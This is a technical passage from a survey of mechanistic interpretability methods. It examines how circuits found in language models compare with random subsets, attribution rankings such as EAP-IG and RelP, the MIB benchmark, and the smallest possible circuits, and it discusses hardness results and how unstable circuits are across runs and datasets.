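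In a small model, a circuit can be ranked against every subset of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a six-head circuit in a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. The circuit scored 0.953, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over 200 random six-head subsets was 0.869, and eight of them (4%) matched or beat the circuit. The model has only 16 heads and thus 8,008 six-head subsets, so about 320 would be at least as good at that rate, though with 200 draws the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 620. Testing all 8,008 would give an exact rank. The paper presents the circuit as better than a typical subset but not uniquely good, and bases its case partly on how clearly the circuit's heads can be interpreted.

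### When every circuit passes

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, found in five Pythia models with Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm. Each circuit beat all 100 random edge sets of its own size. The containment calculation predicts this result, because the circuits in the largest model have on average 2.8% of its edges, and a random set of that size would contain even three needed edges only once in about 45,000 draws. The random edges also did not have to form connected paths, so they were easier to beat than Shi and colleagues' random circuits.

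The 75 circuits differed considerably from one another. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted from the same kind of input shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges. Both still beat every random set, so passing the test is no reason to prefer one over the other, or to think that there is a single circuit to find. The test can reveal a failed search, or a task and ablation so lenient that almost any subset succeeds. The random entry in the MIB benchmark provides the same kind of minimum standard.

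A random comparison is more useful when its outcome is in doubt. In the same experiments, some edges appeared only in circuits for one band of token frequencies. Only 1–2% of these edges were stable across repeated extractions, and on their own they achieved 0% accuracy, so they could easily have been dismissed as noise. But adding them to the edges shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same number of random edges added only 1–3%. The comparison showed that the frequency-specific edges do contribute to the behaviour.

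The size of the gap over random subsets can also be less informative than it looks. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched for the components that make a model expect a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with something inanimate. They scored edges with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which uses gradients at several points between two inputs to estimate the effect of replacing an edge's activation. They then took the smallest tested set of top-ranked edges that reached 85% faithfulness.

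| Model | Circuit's faithfulness | Gap over random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.2% | 87.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.1% | 93.5 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.9% | 87.9 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.6% | 85.6 points |

The two columns are almost identical because the random edge sets scored within about 1.5 points of zero, so the gap nearly equals the circuit's faithfulness. The 85% target therefore guaranteed a gap of at least about 85 points. A large gap also doesn't mean that the circuit handles animacy in general. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the answer nouns, the circuits' accuracy was between 5% and 52%, while the full models scored 84–94%.

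### Controls that are harder to beat

A stricter control compares the circuit's edges with others that are more likely to matter than random ones. Punzo and colleagues removed the 20 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest from each full model, which reduced its faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. They also removed groups of 20 edges ranked between 21st and 200th, using nine consecutive blocks and 100 random selections. The most damaging of these groups still left faithfulness between 0.58 and 0.74. This is much better evidence than the gap over random edges, because EAP-IG had also ranked the comparison edges highly. However, it supports a claim only about the top 20 edges, and the full circuits contain many more.

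Other researchers match the random subsets to the circuit by layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares each group of attention heads with ten random selections of equally many other heads from the same layers. For a greater-than group spread over five layers of a Pythia model, ablating the random heads had no measurable effect, and the paper calls the ratio of the group's effect to the random effect effectively infinite. For a name-mover group in the model OLMoE, the chosen heads had 34 times the effect of the random ones. But the random effect was −0.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5.1, which is indistinguishable from zero, so another ten selections could have given a very different ratio. The difference between the two effects in percentage points would be more stable.

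Matching random heads to the circuit's heads by layer is unreliable when most of the circuit's heads are in the first layer. The damage from ablating random first-layer heads varies widely between selections, probably because every later layer depends on the first. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* advises against using same-layer heads as a tight control in such cases.

A circuit passes a knockout test more easily when the random subsets come only from outside it, because none of them can contain its important edges. The docstring circuit passed such a test but failed when Shi and colleagues drew the subsets from the whole model.

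Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew their random controls from outside the circuit and matched them by size and type, so that a circuit with ten MLP blocks faces a control with ten MLP blocks. They define necessity as

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model normally scores 100%, but scores 80% without the control set and 24% without the circuit, necessity is 0.56. This is also the average reported for circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG. The average was only 0.11 with RelP (relevance patching), which also uses gradients to score components but modifies how the gradients pass back through the model.

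Imperfect matching may partly explain the higher figure. The EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a control drawn from outside the circuit cannot include as many MLP blocks. RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models leave enough blocks outside for a proper match, and their necessity was 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 under EAP-IG. This does not prove that the mismatch is responsible, because the circuits themselves also differ.

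### Other tasks' circuits as controls

A component that every task needs, such as an early MLP block that processes all tokens, will beat matched random components on every task. To test whether circuits are specific to their tasks, Li and Subramani used other tasks' circuits as reference subsets. They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and hard parts of a school science test.

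For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual neurons (about 230,000 to 350,000 per model). The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. Reuse is the share of a typical example's selected components that belong to the task's circuit.

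| Units and scoring method | Necessity, against matched random sets | Specificity gap, against other tasks' circuits | Reuse (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

In the first row, the circuits clearly beat matched random sets, yet ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The 5.4-point average gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Mean ablation gave similar results to zero ablation, with average gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP.

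The circuits are unspecific largely because they share many parts. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined heads and MLP blocks. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

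The near-zero gap does not rule out smaller task-specific parts. A model that has lost 24 of its 26 MLP blocks probably cannot do any of the tasks, so the damage is close to its maximum whichever circuit the researcher ablates. When Li and Subramani selected only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. They also built each task's circuit from the components selected for every example, then ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were absent from another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

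Li and Subramani point out that reuse isn't necessarily a defect, because a model may rely on the same general operations for many behaviours. A small gap is compatible with the claim that the model needs a circuit's components to add numbers, but not with the claim that they are the part of the model that does addition.

Circuits of neurons, by contrast, are specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belong to the task's circuit. In the name task, ablating the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features shared across examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that identify the name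 differ between examples.

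## Does a circuit-finding method beat a simple ranking?

Random subsets are weak baselines because they rarely contain every component a task requires. A subset chosen by a ranking that takes little compute is usually a stronger baseline. Such rankings are often called "magnitude", but the word can refer to three different quantities, which can rank the same components differently.

### Three kinds of magnitude

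Weight magnitude is the size of a learned parameter. A researcher can read it off the model without running any data, so it ranks components in the same order for every task. It ignores how strongly a given input drives a component.

Activation magnitude is the size of a component's output on an input. It doesn't measure whether later components respond to that output or whether the output would differ on another input.

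An absolute attribution score estimates how much the task score would change if the researcher ablated a component. This is closest to what a circuit is meant to capture, but taking the absolute value hides whether the component helps or hurts. Scoring each component separately can also miss backup heads.

In a small example, four neurons each add their activation, multiplied by a weight, to the task score. Ablating a neuron replaces its activation with its value on a counterfactual input.

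| Neuron | Weight | Activation on the input | Activation on the counterfactual | Contribution lost by ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

The top-ranked neuron is neuron 1 by weight size, neuron 2 by activation size, neuron 3 by signed attribution, and neuron 4 by absolute attribution. Neuron 2 has by far the largest activation, but it is equally active on both inputs, so its activation does not distinguish them.

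The full model scores 5 and the empty circuit scores 2. A circuit of the top two neurons has a faithfulness of −0.67 when they are ranked by weight, 1.67 by activation, −0.33 by absolute attribution and 3 by signed attribution. With three neurons, the circuit chosen by absolute attribution reproduces the model exactly, while the one chosen by signed attribution still has a faithfulness of 3 because it leaves out the neuron that lowers the score.

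### What pruning research found

Researchers who prune networks delete weights to make the networks smaller or faster. They have long used magnitude pruning as a baseline, the simplest method, which deletes the weights closest to zero. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared it with two more elaborate methods on a translation model and a large image classifier. The elaborate methods had achieved high compression on small datasets, but their results were inconsistent on these larger tasks, and magnitude pruning did as well or better.

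*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers but could not establish which methods were best, because the papers' results overlapped too little. The results covered 195 combinations of dataset and network, and about half of the papers compared their method with at most one earlier method.

Two other papers, *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) and *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), tested whether it matters which weights a method deletes. Both papers studied methods that choose the weights before training. They shuffled the choice of weights within each layer but kept the number of deletions the same. After training, the shuffled networks were about as accurate as the originals. The methods had found a good number of weights to delete in each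 layer, but which weights they chose within the layer made little difference. Accuracy did fall when Frankle and colleagues shuffled the choices that magnitude pruning makes after training.

Magnitude pruning is a much weaker baseline in large language models, which researchers often prune without retraining. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked weights by multiplying each weight's size by the typical size of the activation it receives. When they used this ranking to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.68 to 7.26, compared with 17.29 when they ranked by weight size alone. A considerably more elaborate method reached 7.22, so a simple ranking was again hard to beat, though this one used activations as well as weight size.

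Circuits resemble this last case because researchers don't retrain a model after ablating the components outside a circuit. Each circuit is also specific to one task, so a ranking that ignores the task is even less suitable.

### How attribution methods rank components

The most direct task-specific ranking comes from activation patching. The researcher ablates components one at a time, using counterfactual inputs, and records how much each ablation changes the task score. This takes a separate run for every component, which is slow for the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small.

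Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these changes from two forward runs and one backward pass. If a component's activation is a on the original input and a′ on the counterfactual, then

estimated contribution = (a − a′) × slope of the task score at a

The version for edges, called edge attribution patching (EAP), takes the difference from the earlier component's output and the slope from the later component's input.

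The slope at one point can misstate the effect of patching. Suppose the task score rises one-for-one with a component's activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. The activation is 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching in the counterfactual activation lowers the task score by 2, but the slope at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as zero.

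EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. If the activation moves from 0 to 4 in five equal steps, the slope is 1 at 0.8 and 1.6 and zero at the other three points. The average slope is 0.4, so the estimate is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, much closer to the true value of 2. The standard version, EAP-IG-inputs, mixes the vectors that represent the two inputs' tokens and runs the model on the result to get the activations. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates the activations themselves, but has to repeat the procedure for each layer.

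RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant fixed at its current value. In the example, an activation of 4 produces a score of 2, so the constant is 0.5 and the estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The estimate is exact here because the counterfactual activation is zero. RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Without this step, the method would count the input twice. For example, when x is 3, x × x is 9, but the slope is 6, so the estimate would be 3 × 6 = 18. Arora and colleagues prove that the halving keeps the total attribution from doubling each time it passes through a gated MLP block, the kind most current language models use.

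These changes can greatly improve the estimates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared each method's scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large with the results of actual patching, using 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. The correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

But a better estimate of individual effects does not always yield a better ranking. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, EAP-IG's scores correlated more closely with activation patching than EAP's did on all six tasks, but EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the patching ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG included that edge and avoided the failure.

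### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare such methods on the same tasks, models and counterfactual inputs. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and hard parts of a school science test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main results cover 11 combinations of task and model, because not every model is suitable for every task.

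Writing f(k) for the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the model's edges, the benchmark computes two scores:

CPR = area under f(k) from k = 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1 over the same range

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, and it has no upper limit. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the model more closely, and 0 is best. The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

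It measures faithfulness at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. These sizes explain how a random ranking scores. Suppose f is 0 for random circuits with up to half the edges. It is 1 with all the edges, because the circuit is then the full model. The distance from 1 forms a rectangle of area 0.5 over the first half of the range and a triangle of area 0.25 over the second, so the CMD is 0.75 and the CPR is the remaining 0.25. The measured random scores are close to this, at 0.68–0.75 for CMD and 0.25–0.32 for CPR.

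The triangle is partly an artifact, because the benchmark takes no measurement between 50% and 100% of the edges. If random circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 90% of the edges, and then improved steadily, the exact area would be 0.95. So a random CMD of 0.75 does not show that random circuits recover a quarter of the behaviour.

The spacing also affects comparisons between good methods. The circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges account for 60% of the weight in the sum, while all those with 1% or less account for about 1.4%. A method whose circuits fail completely at every size up to 2%, but match the model perfectly from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.03, which is EAP-IG-inputs' score on the name task in GPT-2 small. CMD therefore depends little on the very small circuits behind the largest compression ratios, and a researcher who wants to compare those needs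 the faithfulness curve.

The table gives average scores over the 11 combinations. It includes information flow routes (IFR), which score an edge by how closely the earlier component's output resembles the later one's input, without using the task score or a counterfactual. It also includes GIM, a newer method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025). When two token positions carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing, because attention shifts to the other. GIM approximates removing both by spreading attention more evenly during the backward pass.

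| Ranking of edges | Average CMD (lower is better) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| IFR | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| GIM | Comparable to EAP-IG | 2.13 |

On CMD, the large gap is between methods that use the task score and those that don't. IFR did worse than random in three of the 11 combinations. Mueller and colleagues didn't test a ranking by weight size. The attribution methods have similar averages, but some of their individual scores differ widely. On the name task in Qwen, for instance, EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02.

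Exact activation patching, which the other methods try to approximate, was not reliably better. On the name task it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because the method is slow. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

The methods rank differently again on the model with a known circuit. The score is the chance that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73, and EAP-IG-inputs and IFR both 0.71, despite IFR's poor CMD in ordinary models. Exact activation patching scored only 0.28. These results come from one small model trained to contain a particular circuit, but they are a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method has found the right edges.

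Later methods have improved CPR more than CMD. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on Llama 3.1 and got an average CMD of 0.08, the same as plain EAP and slightly better than the 0.10 from EAP-IG-inputs. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to EAP and EAP-IG on both measures.

### Signed or absolute scores

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* deliberately ranks components by absolute score. Signed ranking gives circuits that perform better, but it discards important components that lower performance. Edin and colleagues object to using absolute scores for CMD because a method that correctly identifies a strongly harmful component will add it early, perhaps before the helpful components that offset it, and the benchmark then penalises a correct ranking. The two-neuron circuit in the earlier example has this problem, with a faithfulness of −0.33.

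In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) also found that ranking edges by absolute score can select too many harmful ones. They proposed filling a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores and choosing the rest by absolute score. On validation data, this reduced CMD for the name task in GPT-2 small from 0.041 to 0.022, but it helped in only three of six combinations.

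For the test, they combined the compromise with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The usual greedy procedure instead adds one high-scoring edge at a time, working back from the output.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy selection by absolute score | CMD, combined method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.0308 | 0.0294 |
| Qwen 2.5, names | 0.0374 | 0.0370 |
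| Gemma 2, names | 0.0658 | 0.0760 |
| Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 |
| Gemma 2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 |
| Gemma 2, easy science | 0.0458 | 0.0451 |

The combined method won in four of the six rows, but by tiny margins, and its average is slightly worse (0.077 against 0.075). Nikankin and colleagues also had to tune the share of positive edges for each combination. They report that linear programming maximised the total score much better than the greedy procedure but did not make circuits significantly more faithful. The weak point is probably the attribution scores themselves. Across ten resamplings of the data, 9.1% of the non-negligible edge scores in GPT-2 small changed sign on the name task.

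Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in another entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, improved the scores instead. They averaged three attribution rankings with a learned mask, a set of adjustable on–off weights for the edges. Over three combinations, their average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs, and CMD was 0.03 for both. Arad and colleagues, who reported the shared task's results, concluded that no method clearly won and that the best one depended on the metric. Their tables compare entries' scores on the private test with baseline scores that match those from MIB's public test, so small differences between entries and baselines mean little.

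### Choosing a ranking to compare with

A researcher who claims that a new method finds smaller or more faithful circuits should compare it with a ranking that takes little compute. The ranking should use the same information as the new method, including the counterfactual inputs, and the same components and fill value. At present, the comparison should include at least EAP-IG, which needs only a few runs. The ranking should use signed scores if the circuit is supposed to perform the task well, and absolute scores, or a tested mixture, if it is supposed to match the model.

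A ranking by weight size is too weak a baseline for a circuit that performs one task, because it contains no information about the task. A ranking by activation size is little better for this purpose, but it is a reasonable baseline for other questions, such as whether a few active neurons can reproduce an MLP block's output as well as a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the block.

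Even the best attribution ranking can be a weak baseline when components compensate for one another. In GPT-2's name task, backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated, so scoring heads one at a time can understate how much either group matters. A search that tests components together could do better here, and it should clearly beat the ranking to justify the extra computation. If it does, scoring components one at a time was inadequate, but the search may still have kept components it could have removed.

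## How far is a reported circuit from the smallest possible one?

Counting a circuit's surplus components requires comparing it with the smallest possible circuit. Nobody can compute that circuit for a language model, so researchers use the smallest one found so far. This comparison can prove that a circuit is larger than necessary, but not that it is as small as possible.

### The best-subset problem

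Write G for the set of all the model's components, |C| for the number of components in a circuit C, and f(C) for its faithfulness under a stated ablation. The best subset solves

minimise |C| over all C ⊆ G, subject to |1 − f(C)| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. A researcher who only wants the circuit to perform well would require f(C) ≥ 1 − δ instead. One can also fix the size and look for the most faithful circuit, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, do.

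Ranking components one at a time can miss the smallest sufficient subset when two of them are copies. Suppose the full model scores 10 on a task and the empty circuit scores 0. P and Q each supply the same 8 points, so having both is no better than having one, and R supplies the other 2. Ablating P alone doesn't lower the score, because Q remains, and the same is true of Q, so a ranking by ablation puts R first. Adding components in that order takes R and one of the copies to reach a faithfulness of 0.8, although either copy alone would be enough. Ranking components by what each supplies on its own fixes this case, but at a target of 1 it selects all three components when R and one copy would be enough.

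Effects that cancel cause a different failure. Suppose components A, H and K contribute 4, 5 and −5, so the full model scores 4, and a circuit must score within 10% of that. A alone matches the full model's score. But ranking components by the size of their contribution puts H and K ahead of A, so a circuit built in that order needs all three. A search that tries removing one component at a time also keeps all three, because removing A gives a score of 0, removing H gives −1 and removing K gives 9.

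"Minimal" can therefore mean several things. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality, which they illustrate with a six-component network with two binary inputs, a and b. Component 1 outputs b, components 2 and 3 each output a, components 4 and 5 each output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do 4 and 5, so the network's output always equals b.

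| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Compression ratio against the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.2 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 | 3 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | 1 | 6 |

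The circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 passes every single-removal test, even though components 2 and 3 can be removed together. Only the last grade of minimality requires a circuit to be the best subset.

The lower grades take much less computation to reach. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, a researcher lists the components and looks for a point where adding one more component turns an unfaithful circuit into a faithful one. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 15 tests. Guaranteeing local minimality takes repeated passes through the list and up to about a billion tests.

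### What the hardness results rule out

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed for such searches grows with the size of the network. Their basic problem is to take a multi-layer perceptron, one example and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that example when all other neurons are set to zero.

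This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, computer scientists believe the problem is even harder.

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in shallow networks or when the circuit sought is small. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within any chosen percentage of it. The second result does not rule out a guarantee within some larger fixed factor, such as twice the minimum. Allowing an algorithm a small chance of error does not make the problem tractable. Counting the circuits that qualify is also intractable, so researchers cannot easily tell whether good ones are common enough for a search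 to find by chance.

Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception, since a fast algorithm can find one for a single example. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the greedy search of Conmy and colleagues, which removes an edge if doing so causes little damage, is well suited to finding such circuits. That would explain why the search gives interesting results but leaves surplus edges.

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every network. But a trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, and a search may find the best subset without being able to prove that it is the best. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against such structure. They also point out that the single-example problem can be translated into logical satisfiability, for which existing solvers often work well in practice.

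### Proving a minimum size

Finding a faithful circuit of 20 components proves that the minimum is at most 20. Proving a lower bound requires a different argument. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the example with copies and a target of 1, removing R breaks the model, so every faithful circuit contains R. Removing P and Q together also breaks it, so every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. The minimum is therefore at least two, and since P and R are enough, it is exactly two.

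The argument works only if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The cancelling example violates this condition. Removing any one of A, H and K breaks that model, so the minimum appears to be three, but it is actually one. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the circuit must match the model over a whole continuous range of inputs and fill values, and the range of activations meets certain requirements. A single greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

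They tested this on small image classifiers, using blocking sets of up to three components and software that proves properties of neural networks. Some greedy circuits were the same size as their lower bound, which proves that they are as small as possible.

The stricter standard of faithfulness also made the circuits larger. On handwritten digits, circuits that had to match the model only on sampled inputs averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them stayed within tolerance for all small changes to those inputs. Circuits proven to stay within tolerance averaged 15.8 neurons and took about ten minutes each to find, compared with a third of a second for the sampled ones. The method depends on verification software that cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so for large language models, the size of a reported circuit is only an upper bound on the smallest possible size.

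### Searching without a guarantee

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number z between 0 and 1, called a mask. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each component receives

input = sum over incoming edges of [ z × normal output + (1 − z) × counterfactual output ]

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output probabilities close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of open edges below a target that falls during training. The mask values are sampled from a distribution stretched slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clipped to that range, which lets them settle at exactly 0 or 1. At the end, the researcher rounds any that remain in between.

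Training the masks jointly helps with both toy problems. Once the mask for Q has closed, closing the mask for P would lower the score by 8 points, so P stays. In the cancelling example, the masks for H and K can decrease together while the score stays at 4. But gradient descent can still end at a circuit that is not the smallest.

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) learn masks for individual weights as well as edges, and use zero ablation. They train for three goals: the circuit should predict what the full model predicts, the rest of the model should do no better than chance, and the circuit should be small. The second goal changes the answer to the best-subset problem. In the example with the copies, P and R reproduce the full score, but Q can still supply 8 points when they are removed, so a complete circuit needs all three components.

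A researcher can also use attribution scores to give the masks a good starting point. Mondorf and colleagues rank the edges in each layer by absolute EAP-IG score, convert the ranks to initial probabilities of keeping each edge, and then train the masks for 1,000 steps.

Best-of-N sampling keeps the ranking but tries several versions of it. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for a circuit that explains a model's answer to one particular question. They have another language model write nine paraphrases, score all edges with EAP-IG on each of the ten versions, and build a circuit from the top edges of each ranking. They then run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the most faithful one. Their measure is

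normalised score = 1 − |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M′)|, or 0 if this is negative

where m(M′) is the full model's score on a counterfactual question. If the model scores 4 on the original and 0 on the counterfactual, circuits scoring 3 and 5 both get 0.75.

### Results against rankings

| Task and model | What is equal | Ranking | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (30 sentence templates), GPT-2 small | 3.4% of edges | EAP: KL divergence 3.47 | Edge Pruning: 0.25 |
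| Names in GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5, multiple choice in Qwen 2.5 | Range of circuit sizes | EAP-IG: CMD 0.03, CPR 1.59 | Attribution, then pruning: CMD 0.04, CPR 1.75 |
| Exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, Llama 3.2 1B | Normalised score of about 0.6 | EAP-IG: 51.7% of edges | Best of ten: 1.3% |

The gap in the first row is very large, partly because EAP's ranking is weak. Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so EAP's circuit is far worse than guessing. Bhaskar and colleagues did not include EAP-IG. Their comparison with the greedy search of Conmy and colleagues is more informative about size. Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that was as faithful as a greedy circuit with 3.2%, which is 2.65 times as many. On a version of the task with one template, and on predicting "he" or "she", the methods performed similarly except in the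 smallest circuits.

Compared with EAP-IG (second row), learned masks improved performance (CPR) but did not match the model more closely (CMD). Almost all of the CPR gain came from GPT-2 small, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.37. These results do not settle whether masks find better small circuits, because CMD gives small circuits little weight and the masks were trained to remove at least 97.5% of the edges.

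The third row implies that plain ranking overstates the size needed by a factor of 40. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to interactions between edges, which matter more with only one example to score. On astronomy questions, plain EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to beat random selection.

Choosing the best of several attempts also favours lucky ones, because the paper reports the same score it used to select the circuit. If each of ten circuits had a 10% chance of matching the model by accident, at least one would match 65% of the time. Wu and Barez checked this by taking the best of ten random circuits, whose score stayed near 0.2 up to 50,000 edges. Luck with random edges therefore cannot explain a score of 0.6 at 5,000. However, adding random noise to the original ranking also produced some small, faithful circuits, though fewer than using paraphrases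 did. Some of the benefit probably comes from trying ten similar circuits and keeping the best.

### Different circuits from different runs

The best subset need not be unique. In the example with copies, P and R do as well as Q and R, and the two circuits share only R.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks, changing only the random starting point. The circuits for the name task all kept about 2.6% of the edges, with KL divergences of about 0.27–0.30, but any two shared only about 52–64% of their combined edges. For the pronoun task, the overlap was about 42–50%. As with the copying circuits in the Pythia models, there is no good reason to call any one of these circuits the circuit for its task.

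Circuits also change with the data used to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on the name task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They imitated collecting new data with the bootstrap, which draws examples at random from the existing dataset, repeating some and leaving out others. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two of these circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. The overlap was 79% with newly generated datasets and 80% with paraphrased prompts.

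One cause is that an edge's importance varies between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of ablating edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. An edge near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit when a few examples change.

The choice of settings had an even larger effect. The researchers varied the attribution method, the fill value and the way of combining scores across examples. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven combinations gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of inputs, but their sizes ranged from 10 to 28 edges. The smallest and largest of these six shared only three edges. A researcher could thus report compression ratios that differ by a factor of 2.8 at nearly the same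 error.

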